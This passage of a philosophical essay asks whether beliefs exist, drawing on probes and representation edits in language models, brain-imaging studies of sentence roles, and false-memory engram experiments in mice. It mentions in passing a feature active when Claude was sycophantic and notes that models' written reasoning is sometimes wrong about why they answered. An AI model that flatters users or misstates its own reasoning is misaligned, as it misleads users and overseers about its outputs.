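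This still only concerns how the model answers questions about truth, whereas the woman with the umbrella also acts on her belief that it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein sketch a better test. The experimenter gives the model a prompt in which it is raining, you don't want to get wet, and you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The experimenter then shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the representation has combined with a goal to produce advice, as a belief would.

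One could make the test stricter by changing the goal. Before the edit, the model should advise someone who *wants* to get wet to leave the umbrella at home, but afterwards it should not favor taking it or leaving it. An edit that merely made the word "umbrella" less likely would pass the first test and fail this one.

Two of the requirements are partly for the researchers' benefit. Someone might store beliefs about numbers and beliefs about cities in completely different ways and still have both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, saying that a model without a uniform representation might still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation would carry them all. Failing the uniformity requirement is therefore weak evidence for eliminativism, while failing the use requirement would be much stronger evidence, at least about the representation in question.

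### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Truth probes test one statement at a time. Chalmers has a more ambitious aim, propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system's behaviour in terms of its attitudes to propositions. His central challenge is to build a "thought logging" system that would list these attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement that moving the queen to a certain square would probably win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

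The idea goes back to David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes and desires. Nobody knows that much about a person, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network, so they can try to solve Lewis's problem in practice.

Chalmers thinks that most theories of what gives a state its content appeal to information (what the state correlates with), use (what it brings about) or both. Probes rely on information, and interventions rely on use. He discusses a study by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) that combined the two methods. They trained a network to play the board game Othello, and then trained probes to read from its activations which squares had black or white pieces. When they changed the activations so that the probes would read a black piece as white, the network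 made moves that suited the altered board. This is better evidence that the network represented the position than decoding alone would be.

Researchers have made more progress with concepts than with propositions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list in which almost every number is zero. Chalmers describes one that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. It had 34 million units, of which only around 100 were active at a time. Just under half of all the units seemed to have an interpretable meaning. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Running such an autoencoder alongside a model and recording the active units would give a rough log of concepts.

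However, a log of concepts leaves out a lot. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the proposition wouldn't be enough either. Chalmers points out that it matters a great deal whether a system believes that banks often deny loans to members of some group or has this as a goal.

Propositions are harder to record than concepts, partly because there are so many of them. A list of 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs is manageable, but those words can form 100 million sentences like "cats chase dogs", too many for each to have its own unit. Researchers therefore have to find out how a model combines concepts. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made a start in 2024 with one probe for names, another for countries, and a third that detects which name goes with which country. Using all three, they could read from a model's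 activations that, for example, Greg lives in Italy.

Attitudes are also hard to identify. Researchers can train a truth probe on sentences they know to be true or false, which are easy to find, but to train a probe for goals they would need examples in which they already knew the model's goals. Some models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, often including goals and probabilities, but these accounts are incomplete and sometimes wrong about why the model gave its answer. An autoencoder's units can be hard to classify too. One was active when Claude was being sycophantic, but it is possible to flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so the unit may reflect a tendency to flatter rather than a thought about flattery.

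Chalmers avoids some philosophical trouble by introducing "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal that it be at 70. Engineers may find this notion useful, but it makes attitudes too easy to have to settle whether beliefs exist, since an eliminativist could accept everything Chalmers says about the thermostat. Chalmers treats whether AI systems have genuine beliefs as a separate question, and he thinks it may partly be a dispute about words.

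### Binding words to roles

A system that believes that cats chase dogs needs some way to represent that cats are doing the chasing. The simplest way to represent a sentence in a network is to give each word a list of numbers, called a vector, and add the vectors up. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). If we leave out "chase", which adds the same vector to both sentences, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both have the code (4, 3), so the code doesn't show which animal is chasing.

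Smolensky's tensor product representations solve this problem by giving the roles vectors as well. Suppose that the vector for the subject is (1, 1) and the vector for the object is (1, −1). To bind a word to a role, multiply each number in the word's vector by each number in the role's vector, and arrange the results in a two-by-two table. "Cats" as subject gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

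The code for a sentence is the sum of the tables for its parts. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then have the codes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column is just the old sum, (4, 3), in both cases. The second column shows who is chasing whom.

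The words are easy to recover. Adding the two numbers in each row and halving the result gives the subject, which for the first sentence is (1, 2), or "cats". Subtracting the second number in each row from the first and halving the result gives the object, which is (3, 1), or "dogs".

An experimenter can also replace one word. If the vector for "foxes" is (2, 0), subtracting the table for "cats" as subject and adding the one for "foxes" as subject gives

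$$\begin{pmatrix}5&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four numbers have changed, yet the object is still exactly "dogs". As in the network about rain and the car, no number belongs to a single item, but the items can still be separated. Since both sentences consist of the same words and roles, a network that worked like this would also have the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked.

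### Replacing a network's codes

McCoy and colleagues call their method for finding such structure DISCOVER. It allows for codes in which the numbers have been stretched, rotated and shifted, so that nobody could see the pattern by looking:

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a word or other element, $r_i$ is the vector for its role, and $\otimes$ is the multiplication just described. $W$ and $b$ do the stretching and shifting. The experimenters decide which roles to try, for example first, second and third. They then adjust the vectors, $W$ and $b$ until the formula's codes are as close as possible to the network's. Finally, they substitute the formula's codes for the network's and check the output.

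The first tests used small networks that reverse lists of letters. When each role gave a letter's position from both ends of the list, the formula's codes worked at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten networks. The codes worked badly when roles gave only the position from the left, or when they identified a letter's position by its neighbours, although the neighbour scheme had 729 roles instead of 21. The larger scheme's failure is reassuring, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers might have fitted anything. A scheme without positions also failed, except in networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original positions don't matter.

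The seven language models were GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, OLMo-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen3-14b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. For each one, McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder, separate from the model, to reconstruct a list or sentence from the activations for the full stop that followed it. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, whether it received the model's codes or the formula's. But like a probe, the decoder may use information that the language model ignores.

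The experimenters therefore tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on doing arithmetic, solving syllogisms, working out what short computer programs would return, and rewriting sentences in three ways, such as making them passive. In all 25 layers, they replaced the model's codes for the part of the prompt that varied from question to question. The model's accuracy on every task stayed within about 2.4 per cent of its original level.

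They then edited the codes in 31 ways, and on average the model gave the answer appropriate to the edited input in 90.3% of cases. For example, when they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, the model's answer changed correctly from −14 to −34. Some edits moved a whole clause from the object of a sentence to its subject, which could also require the model to change a verb from singular to plural. These edits worked in 95.8% of cases. Editing the codes at a word's own position was nearly enough to replace that word, but moving a word to a new role required editing the codes of other words too. The model therefore apparently spreads information about structure more widely than information about which words are present.

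Successful edits do not prove that the model binds words to roles. The model might instead have learned unrelated codes for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", and the formula could have copied each of them separately. McCoy and colleagues ruled this out by withholding some pairs while they fitted the formula. For example, they might fit it on sentences with "scientist" as an object but never as a subject, then use it to produce the code for a sentence with "scientist" as its subject. If the codes for different pairs were unrelated, the pairs used for fitting would give no information about the withheld ones. For a sentence with three withheld pairs, the best strategy would then be to put the three words into the three empty places at random, which is right one time in six.

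The formula did substantially better than this for all seven language models and for five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS, all except arithmetic. The test resembles Evans's eleventh name, but the unfamiliar pairs were new only to the formula and may have appeared many times in the models' training data. The test therefore shows that the models' codes are systematic, but not that the models would handle a word in a role it never had in that data. McCoy and colleagues note that networks have often done badly at this.

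### Exact symbols or approximate ones?

Smolensky and his co-authors take these results to support limitivism, partly because the formula and the edits usually worked but sometimes failed. If GPT-OSS were an exact symbol system and the researchers had found its symbols, an average of 0.903 would be too low.

Their other reason is a result about complex sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". They trained the decoder on real codes from the language models. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences without a mistake from real codes in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's codes, which it had never seen in training. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real codes have an imperfect symbolic structure. The decoder learned to rely on that structure, so it did better when the formula supplied a perfect version.

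This is a good argument that the structure is in the codes, because otherwise the decoder could not have learned to use it. It is a weaker argument that the structure is only approximate. The activations at a full stop probably contain much besides the sentence, including whatever helps the model predict the next word, and the formula leaves all this out. An implementationalist could therefore say that the symbols are exact but stored alongside other information, which interferes with the decoder but need not interfere with the model's own processing.

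The tests on GPT-OSS give this reply some support. The model solved only 76% of the syllogisms. If many of its errors came from imprecise symbols in its representation of the question, replacing its codes with the formula's perfect ones should have raised its accuracy, as perfect symbols did for the decoder. The replacement hardly changed its accuracy on any task, so its mistakes about syllogisms must come mostly from how it processes the symbols later. That later processing could still be only approximately symbolic, so a limitivist can keep their view.

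The average of 0.903 is also ambiguous. The experimenters chose the roles by hand and assumed the same ones for every layer. If they chose slightly wrong roles, some edits would fail even in an exact symbol system. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the departures from exact structure might be just noise.

Limitivists could make their view easier to test by saying which limit they mean. McCoy and colleagues suggest unlimited training, unlimited size and the absence of noise, but don't choose among them. Evidence that the errors shrink steadily towards zero in larger or better-trained models would favour limitivism. If the errors levelled off instead, the departures from symbolic structure would look like a lasting part of how the models work, and we would want to know what function they serve.

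Eliminativism about symbols does worse. In Smolensky's strict sense, it implies that any match between the symbolic theory and the network is a coincidence. If so, we couldn't expect to supply the right codes for unfamiliar pairs, or to move a clause and have the verb change to match. A more cautious eliminativist can still object to the choice of tasks, because a short conventional program could do each of them perfectly, so we would expect a network to develop symbolic structure for them. McCoy and colleagues agree that most uses of ordinary language are only partly systematic, and that networks handle these uses better than any known symbolic method. A theory that covered both kinds of task might not need symbols, or might treat them as a special case.

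For full stops after complex sentences, positions counted from both ends of the sentence worked best as roles, better than grammatical roles such as subject and object. The structure there is more like a numbered list of words than the kind of mental sentence Fodor had in mind. But when GPT-OSS had to do something with a sentence, grammatical roles worked better, and edits based on word order alone mostly failed.

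A model can put "The spy helped the poet" into the passive without accepting that the spy helped the poet, so these results don't yet concern belief. McCoy and colleagues tested what the model represents about a sentence, while truth probes test whether it marks a sentence as true. A model would need to do both to have a belief.

An experiment could look for both content and attitude at once. One prompt might report as news that a doctor helped a lawyer, while another says that a novelist thought of writing a scene in which this happens. Suppose the experimenter swaps the doctor and the lawyer in the model's codes for each prompt. After the news report, the model should change its advice about who ought to thank whom. After the prompt about the novelist, it should change its description of the scene but not advise anyone to thank anyone. If the experimenter could then find what distinguishes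 the codes for the reported sentence from those for the imagined one, and transfer that difference to the codes for a third sentence, she would be editing the attitude as well as the content.

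## Evidence from brains

Researchers can read and replace every number inside a language model. Neuroscientists can only record a brain's activity coarsely, or record a small part of it in detail, and they have few ways of changing it. But when we talk about beliefs and desires, we have people and other animals in mind, so findings about brains bear on the original question more directly than findings about networks do.

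### Mental categories and brain regions

To study a mental function, neuroscientists usually choose a task that should require it and record which parts of the brain become more active. The most common method is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The list of functions researchers assume in designing these studies is called a "cognitive ontology". Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, traces the term to Cathy Price and Karl Friston (2005), who wanted a one-to-one match between functions and brain structures. Many of the functions, such as memory and attention, come from everyday talk about the mind, so such a match would have given folk psychology some support.

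The match is poor because one function typically activates many structures, and one structure takes part in many functions. For example, the left posterior lateral fusiform, a patch on the underside of the brain, is active when people read words, categorize animals by appearance, and process what they see or touch more generally. Price and Friston suggested relabelling its function "sensorimotor integration", which covers all three. Critics replied that this label is too broad to explain anything, and that a region's function may simply depend on the task.

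Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues (2010) pooled imaging studies to see whether five terms from self-control research correspond to different patterns of brain activation. Response selection had a distinct pattern. Working memory, response inhibition and cognitive control did not differ clearly from one another, and the data on task switching were unclear. The results supported two or three categories instead of five, although the team warned that its data were noisy. Michael Anderson goes further and gives each brain region a profile of how strongly it responds to many kinds of task, instead of looking for a single function.

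Researchers also reason in the opposite direction, from an active brain region to a mental process, which is called reverse inference. Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used a database of published results to estimate how strongly the activity supports such an inference. His example was Broca's area, one of the best-known language regions.

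| | Broca's area active | Broca's area not active |
|---|---|---|
| Language task | 166 | 703 |
| Other task | 199 | 2,154 |

Broca's area was active in 19 per cent of the comparisons that involved language and 8 per cent of those that did not. Suppose someone thinks beforehand that a person is as likely as not to be using language. On learning that Broca's area is active, she should raise her estimate to

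$$\frac{166/869}{166/869+199/2353}\approx 0.69.$$

Activation in Broca's area is weak evidence of language processing, and it is weaker still if language processing was less likely to begin with. Across the whole database, only 45 per cent of the activations in Broca's area came from language tasks.

An active region may not be necessary for the task. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* found that the brain's language areas respond when people think about the meaning of events in pictures, but that people can do this without them. The case for some categories is stronger than for others. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* defends the view that the language areas form a real unit in the brain, separate from their surroundings.

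Little about belief follows from this evidence. Working memory and response inhibition are abilities, whereas the belief that it will rain is a single state with a content. Finding a region that did nothing but working memory would not locate anyone's belief about the rain, and if neuroscientists never found such a region, the belief could still be a pattern within one region or across several. Similarly, a laptop uses the same memory chip for writing a letter and doing accounts, but the letter is still stored there. The many-to-many mapping is a problem for anyone who expected every everyday mental category to have its own place in the brain. Fodor, who thought psychology was autonomous from neuroscience, did not expect the categories to map onto the brain in this way.

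### Who did what to whom

To find contents, researchers have to look at patterns of activity within a region. In *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex*, Frankland and Greene (2015) looked for patterns that differ between sentences such as "the dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog". The words are the same, so a region whose activity differs between the sentences must register who did what to whom.

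They found such patterns in the left mid-superior temporal cortex, a region on the side of the brain near the ear. When people read sentences such as "the grandfather kicked the baby" and "the baby kicked the grandfather", these patterns also predicted activity in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

In another experiment, 25 people read sentences such as "the girl scratched the cat". The sentences combined four nouns and five verbs to express 60 propositions, and each person saw every proposition six times, sometimes in the active voice and sometimes in the passive. Frankland and Greene trained classifiers on the sentences with some of the verbs and tested them on the others. For example, a classifier might learn the pattern of brain activity for the man as agent (the one who does something) from sentences about scratching and blocking, then be tested on sentences in which the man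 chased someone. The classifiers passed this test, and the agent and the patient (the one it is done to) seemed to have their own neighbouring brain areas. Frankland and Greene compared these areas to data registers, the places in a computer that hold the current value of a variable.

Greene explains in Neuroscience News' *Building New Thoughts* why the brain needs something like this. The brain can't have a group of neurons already set aside for the thought that Joe Biden beat Vladimir Putin at Scrabble, so people must have a way to build that thought when they hear the sentence.

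In *Two Ways to Build a Thought*, Frankland and Greene (2020) tested more people, using sentences they had almost certainly never seen. They scanned 55 people and analysed data from 48, after excluding five who did badly on comprehension questions and two who moved too much. Each person read 240 sentences once each, such as "the crow surprised the moose", built from six animals and eight verbs. For each small cube of brain, the researchers used 200 of the sentences to train a statistical model of how the parts of a sentence affected activity, then used the model to predict the response to the other 40.

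A search of the whole brain found one region where the predictions worked, at the front near the midline. There the model could also distinguish "the crow surprised the moose" from "the moose surprised the crow" (*P* = 0.012, the probability of a result at least this strong if the region carried no such information).

Frankland and Greene then asked what kind of role the activity reflects. A cow that approaches a goose has the narrow role of approacher, which belongs to one verb, and the broad role of agent, which many verbs share. They compared models that used narrow roles, broad roles, or only the nouns.

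| Region | Narrow roles | Broad roles | Nouns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the brain (anterior-medial prefrontal cortex) | predicts activity (*P* = 0.008) | no (*P* = 0.64) | no (*P* = 0.28) |
| Left mid-superior temporal cortex | no (*P* = 0.41) | weak trend (*P* = 0.078) | no |
| Part of the hippocampus | worse than chance (*P* = 0.04) | no (*P* = 0.92) | no (*P* = 0.97) |

The narrow roles are much like the features "John-as-lover" and "Mary-as-beloved", which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought could not explain systematicity. Broad roles are closer to what they wanted, because "cow" as agent is then the same part in many different thoughts. The brain may use both kinds, but the evidence for broad roles in the temporal region is weaker. A search within the region found a small cluster that passed the usual threshold (*P* = 0.03), but the follow-up test in the table did not quite reach it.

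The hippocampus, which is important for memory, showed the opposite effect from the frontal region. Sentences that shared a combination, such as "the moose surprised the hawk" and "the moose surprised the cow", had patterns there that were *less* alike than those of other sentences. Frankland and Greene suggest that this keeps similar memories apart. If so, the hippocampus partly avoids the kind of overlap that damaged responses in the three-unit network, but loses the generalization that overlap allows.

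The 2020 analysis gave little support to the claim that the brain represents agent and patient in separate areas. It found no significant difference in the information the two neighbouring areas carried (*P* = 0.71). An earlier analysis of some of the same scans had supported the claim, so the result seems to depend on the method.

The code may also be less uniform than a written formula. Frankland and Greene (2019), in *A representational asymmetry for composition in the human left-middle temporal gyrus*, reanalyzed the 25-person experiment, training separate classifiers for each verb. In a nearby region, the classifiers could identify who was chased but not who did the chasing. A formula such as chased(dog, cat) treats the two roles alike, so it gives no reason to expect this difference. The difference would make sense if, as some linguists think, a verb combines with its object before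 its subject. In the 48-person data, however, a model built on that order did not do significantly better than one built on the reverse order (*P* = 0.21).

These studies provide their strongest evidence on whether an observer can decode the content. *Identifying thematic roles from neural representations* reports that classifiers trained on some people's brain responses to short videos could identify, in a person left out of the training, whether, say, a rabbit was punching or being punched. Their accuracy was 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. This accuracy is modest, but it suggests that different brains encode these roles in similar ways, which would help the case for implementationalism, though the view does not strictly require it.

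The evidence that the brain *uses* these patterns is indirect. The link with the amygdala is what we would expect if the emotional response depended on the patterns for who kicked whom, but the patterns and the response could both depend on some other part of the brain. The experimenters did not change any of the patterns, so the experiments also do not show whether one content can change without others.

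They also provide little evidence about belief as such. The people in the scanner understood that the moose chased the cow, but presumably none of them believed it. Comparing news with fiction, as suggested for language models, could help here too. *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production* reports that research on how the brain supports sentence-level meaning has only just started, and moving from meaning to belief is a further step.

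### Reactivating memories in mice

Experiments on mice avoid a weakness of the imaging studies because experimenters can intervene in the brain. The physical trace of a memory is called an engram. Since about 2012, researchers have been able to label some of an engram's cells and switch them on later.

*Orchestrated ensemble activities constitute a hippocampal memory engram* explains how the labelling works. Neurons that have just been active switch on a gene called c-fos. The experimenters alter the mice so that this gene also leads the neurons to make a light-sensitive protein. The drug doxycycline stops the neurons from making this protein. When the experimenters take a mouse off the drug and put it in a new box, the neurons that are active there become sensitive to light. The experimenters then put the mouse back on the drug so that no more neurons are labelled. Light sent through an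 optical fibre can then make the labelled neurons fire.

*Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research* describes an experiment in which Xu Liu and colleagues used this method. They gave mice an electric shock in one box and labelled hippocampal neurons that were active at the time. The next day the mice froze in that box, as frightened mice do, but not in a different one. When the experimenters shone the light in the second box, the mice froze there too.

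Perhaps the light simply frightened the mice, or the labelled neurons were part of a general alarm. Steve Ramirez and colleagues ran an experiment that makes this less likely, which the laboratory recounts in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*. It had four steps:

1. They put mice in box A, where nothing bad happened, and labelled the neurons that were active.
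2. They moved the mice to box B and gave them shocks there, while using light to reactivate the neurons from box A.
3. They put the mice back in box A without any light. The mice froze, although they had never received a shock there.
4. They put the mice in box C, which was new to them. The mice froze very little.

The last step matters most. If the procedure had only made the mice more fearful, they should have frozen in box C as well.

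The experimenters knew that the labelled neurons had to do with box A because they had labelled them while the mouse was in that box, not because they had decoded the neurons' firing. They could not have told from the cells alone whether the mouse was remembering the box's smell, shape or floor.

The evidence of use is much better. Switching the cells on can produce fear, and switching such cells off during recall reduced fear in an experiment by Denny and colleagues, described in the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*. The location of the cells also matters. According to the review, Ramirez and colleagues could create the false memory with cells in the dentate gyrus, one part of the hippocampus, but not with cells in CA1, another part.

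The mice's low fear in box C suggests that the experimenters' change was fairly specific to one memory. But *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* describes the result as a hybrid memory, formed because the reactivated neurons interfered with what the mice were learning in box B. This is more like adding one pattern to another than inserting a sentence into a list, and it is roughly what moderatists would predict.

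Two other results in the review are relevant to forgetting. Guskjolen and colleagues used light to restore adult mice's lost memories from infancy. This supports the realist reply that a forgotten belief may still be stored. Golbabaei and colleagues found that as new neurons grow in the dentate gyrus, memory cells there gradually become less specific and mice generalize their fear to other places. Such a mouse still remembers something, but there may be no good answer to whether it remembers one particular box or boxes in general.

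It is less clear that the mouse *believes* that box A is dangerous. Freezing could be a conditioned response that the box triggers, as a doctor's hammer triggers a kick. A belief should combine with other things the mouse knows and wants. Suppose an experimenter teaches a mouse that pressing a lever stops a shock, and then gives it the false memory. If the mouse goes to the lever when it returns to box A, even though it never used a lever there, the memory has combined with separate knowledge and a desire to avoid pain. If the mouse can only freeze, the memory doesn't seem to qualify as a belief.

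### What experimenters can do to networks but not to brains

In the best experiments on language models, such as McCoy and colleagues' edits to sentences, researchers both decode a content and change it. They cannot currently do anything comparable in people.

One obstacle is the scanner's low resolution. In the 48-person study, each measurement came from a cube two millimetres wide, which contains more than 100,000 neurons. The scanner took 3.5 seconds to image the brain, as long as each sentence was on the screen. Two patterns of firing that differ only in individual neurons or in moment-to-moment timing could therefore look the same. This also makes it hard to test hypotheses about how the brain binds words to roles, such as the hypothesis that it uses tensor products, or the proposal in *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* that separate groups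 of neurons stand for a word and for its role.

Experimenters can also run a language model twice from exactly the same state, changing one number between runs. They can't do this with people, who remember the first sentence when they read the second and whose attention wanders. Above all, neuroscientists cannot impose on someone's temporal cortex the pattern it would have had if the dog and the man had swapped places.

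Researchers can impose neural activity in mice, but only crudely. The labelling captures neurons that were active at any point while the mouse was off the drug, whatever they were doing, and the light makes them fire together, though they may normally fire in a certain order. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* leaves open whether artificial reactivation involves the same content as natural recall. A mouse might freeze because it remembers the box, or because it feels an unexplained dread that the box once caused.

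It is easier with brains than with language models to test whether a state combines with desires as a belief should. A hungry mouse plainly wants food, and an experimenter can make it more or less hungry, whereas it is hard to tell what a language model wants, if anything.

### Do neural circuits carry content?

In *How to be an Eliminativist*, Rosenberg (2022) thinks that the case for eliminativism can now rest on neuroscientific findings instead of philosophical argument. Churchland could only predict what a finished neuroscience would contain, but Rosenberg thinks enough of it now exists to show that the brain controls behaviour without beliefs.

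Rosenberg's main evidence is research on how rats find their way around. "Place cells" in the hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place. They combine signals from "grid cells" and other neurons in a neighbouring region, and these signals vary with the animal's position, direction and speed. Neuroscientists can tell from these cells where a rat is and which way it is heading, and can predict which path it will choose, without treating it as a rational agent. Rosenberg concludes that the order and strength of the firing are enough to explain how the rat finds its way. The cells do for the rat what beliefs about its surroundings would do, but he thinks nothing in them is *about* anything, so nothing in them could be true or false. He thinks the same is true of people, since human brains have the same kinds of neurons in similar arrangements.

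A functionalist will find this a strange argument for eliminativism, since on her view any state that plays the causal role of a belief is a belief. Rosenberg needs to show that content requires something the causal role cannot supply.

Neuroscientists constantly talk about representation, which is an obvious difficulty for Rosenberg. He replies that they have redefined the word, and he takes the new definition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. As Rosenberg reports it, an internal state represents something if the organism exploits a relation between the two to do something it has evolved or learned to do. The state may correlate with the thing, or a set of states may have a structure that corresponds to it. Shea sets aside four features that may belong to the thoughts of whole persons: consciousness, justification, a role in giving reasons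 to others, and a structure like that of sentences. Rosenberg treats this as an admission that neuroscience has found nothing like a belief.

Ramirez's mice show why someone might still want to speak of content. A mouse freezes in box A, where it never received a shock. An eliminativist can correctly explain this entirely by causes: certain cells fired in box A, the shock strengthened their link to fear, and they fired again when the mouse returned. But this explanation leaves out that something has gone wrong. Mice learn to fear places because this helps them avoid harm, and it helps only if the cells linked to fear are the ones that respond to the dangerous place. Here they respond to a safe one. Calling this a misrepresentation captures what it has in common with other mistakes, such as a rat turning left for food that is on the right, although the neurons involved may be quite different.

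Experimenters can also test for misrepresentation. Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, had mice run along a virtual corridor and lick for a reward at one location. When the experimenters stimulated cells that normally fired near the reward, the mice became more likely to lick at the wrong location. The experimenters chose the cells by the location their activity corresponded to, and correctly predicted the mistake. Rosenberg could describe this using only the cells' firing, but he would need the relation between the cells and the location to explain why those cells were the right ones to stimulate.

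So representation helps explain findings in neuroscience, and some of these explanations concern whether a representation is right or wrong. But this is still not enough for belief, because nothing in the experiment determines whether the mouse's state means that the box is dangerous, that a shock happened there, or just "freeze". In folk psychology these are different contents, and the last is an order rather than a belief.

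Rosenberg's step from rats to people is weak for the same reason. A navigation system may not need to distinguish a dog chasing a man from a man chasing a dog, but people do so easily, and imaging can detect the difference in their brains. Rosenberg also seems to require too much of beliefs. If a belief had to play a part in giving reasons to others, infants and cats would have no beliefs, and most people think they do have them. Place cells are therefore poor evidence either for or against propositional attitudes in people.

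### Separate categories for separate purposes

Dewhurst proposes that folk psychology describes the "coarse-grained" behaviour of whole persons, while neuroscience describes the fine-grained mechanisms that produce it. On this view, to say that someone believes something is to say that they are likely to act as though it were true. Dewhurst thinks eliminativists and their usual opponents both mistakenly take folk psychology literally, as an attempt to describe mechanisms in the brain, and differ only about whether neuroscience will confirm that description. If neuroscientists replace working memory and response inhibition with some new category, they have corrected neuroscience, and Dewhurst sees no reason for anyone else to change how they talk about people in everyday life.

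Dewhurst allows for elimination only in neuroscience, where researchers should stop using "belief" to describe neural mechanisms if it turns out to be useless for that purpose. He also accepts that everyday talk can change. People already say that their serotonin is low when they feel miserable, as they once learned to talk about the unconscious. But he thinks that such changes happen through culture, and that no discovery about the brain obliges anyone to make them.

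This is a good answer to eliminativists who argue from the many-to-many mapping, since people who explain why someone is carrying an umbrella by citing a belief about rain make no claim about the fusiform gyrus. It is less convincing as an account of everything people mean when they attribute beliefs. Egan's robot acts just like a believer, but people would stop saying it believed anything once they learned about the Martians, so what produces the behaviour matters to them. A tribunal that asks which belief led an employer to dismiss a worker also wants more than a description of how the employer tends to behave. Dewhurst says no discovery in cognitive science could falsify a belief report, but these cases suggest that some could.

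Dewhurst's view is closer to moderatism than to the other two positions, since he thinks that belief reports capture real patterns and accepts that the reports may not match the brain. But he thinks they describe something other than neural processes, so they are not even approximate descriptions of those processes. If he is right, a mismatch between belief reports and the brain is not an argument for eliminativism. His view does not support implementationalism, though implementationalists could still be right about what produces the patterns.

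His division also leaves scientific psychology in an awkward position, because psychologists study beliefs too. In *When does 'Folk Psychology' Count as Folk Psychological?*, Hochstein objects to the common view that explaining behavior by beliefs and desires is still folk psychology when a scientific theory does it. The words come from ordinary language, but so do "time", "space" and "motion", and nobody calls modern physics folk physics. Physicists changed the inferences they draw using the word "time". In everyday life, two events either happen at the same time or they don't, but in physics this can depend on the observer.

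Hochstein thinks psychologists have changed how they use "belief" in a similar way. The theory of planned behaviour, for example, predicts what people will do from their beliefs and intentions, but also from social norms and how much control they think they have. In everyday life, people tend to ignore such influences and explain actions by attitudes alone. Hochstein keeps the distinction between scientific and folk psychology, but he thinks the same word can be used in both. On his view, a use of "belief" is scientific if theory and experiment inform it, and folk psychological if they don't.

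He argues that neuroscientists need these theories because they have to know what a system does before they can explain how it does it. His example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 work on the nerve impulse. Their equations described how the current changes over time but did not identify the mechanism behind it. Even so, later researchers knew from the equations what any proposed mechanism would have to produce. A good theory of how beliefs and intentions affect action could constrain theories of the brain in the same way.

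If Hochstein is right, the two domains cannot be as independent as Dewhurst suggests. Suppose psychologists find that people's intentions and their sense of control separately affect what they do. Neuroscientists then have to find a mechanism that produces this result, and if the brain could not contain one, the psychologists would have to reconsider their theory. Dewhurst could accept this by distinguishing persons from mechanisms rather than folk psychology from science, but discoveries about one would then matter to the other.

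Hochstein points out that scientific theories can be false, and that scientists knowingly use false ones. For example, physicists model how a liquid freezes by treating its volume as infinite. His argument is a problem for eliminativists who expect a mature science to do without the concept of belief, because it removes an easy reason for discounting the sciences that already use it. But it does not show that beliefs exist. Moderatists can welcome the argument because it lets psychologists use "belief" as an idealization, while implementationalists would need a mechanism that fits the theory.

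## Evidence from behaviour

People can test whether someone has a belief by observing her behaviour, without examining her brain. If a man thinks his neighbour believes that it will rain, he can predict that she will say so when asked, take in the washing, and refuse to bet on a dry afternoon. But she might say that rain is likely, leave the washing out, and take or refuse the bet depending on how he words it. Ascribing the belief to her would then do very little to help him predict what she does.

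Behaviour can show whether ascribing a belief helps to predict what a system will do across different questions, wordings and choices. This is the natural test for moderatism, because moderatists claim that belief reports are useful approximations. An experimenter can measure how often the predictions fail and look for what the failures have in common. This test bears less on the other two positions, because eliminativists never denied that belief talk is useful, and implementationalists need evidence about causes inside the system, which behaviour alone cannot provide. For example, Egan's robot would pass any such test, although the beliefs that cause its movements belong to the Martians.

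Language models are convenient subjects because an experimenter can present the same problem to a model in many ways, each time in a new conversation. The model cannot see its earlier answers, so it cannot adjust later ones to match them.

### One degree of belief, sixteen answers

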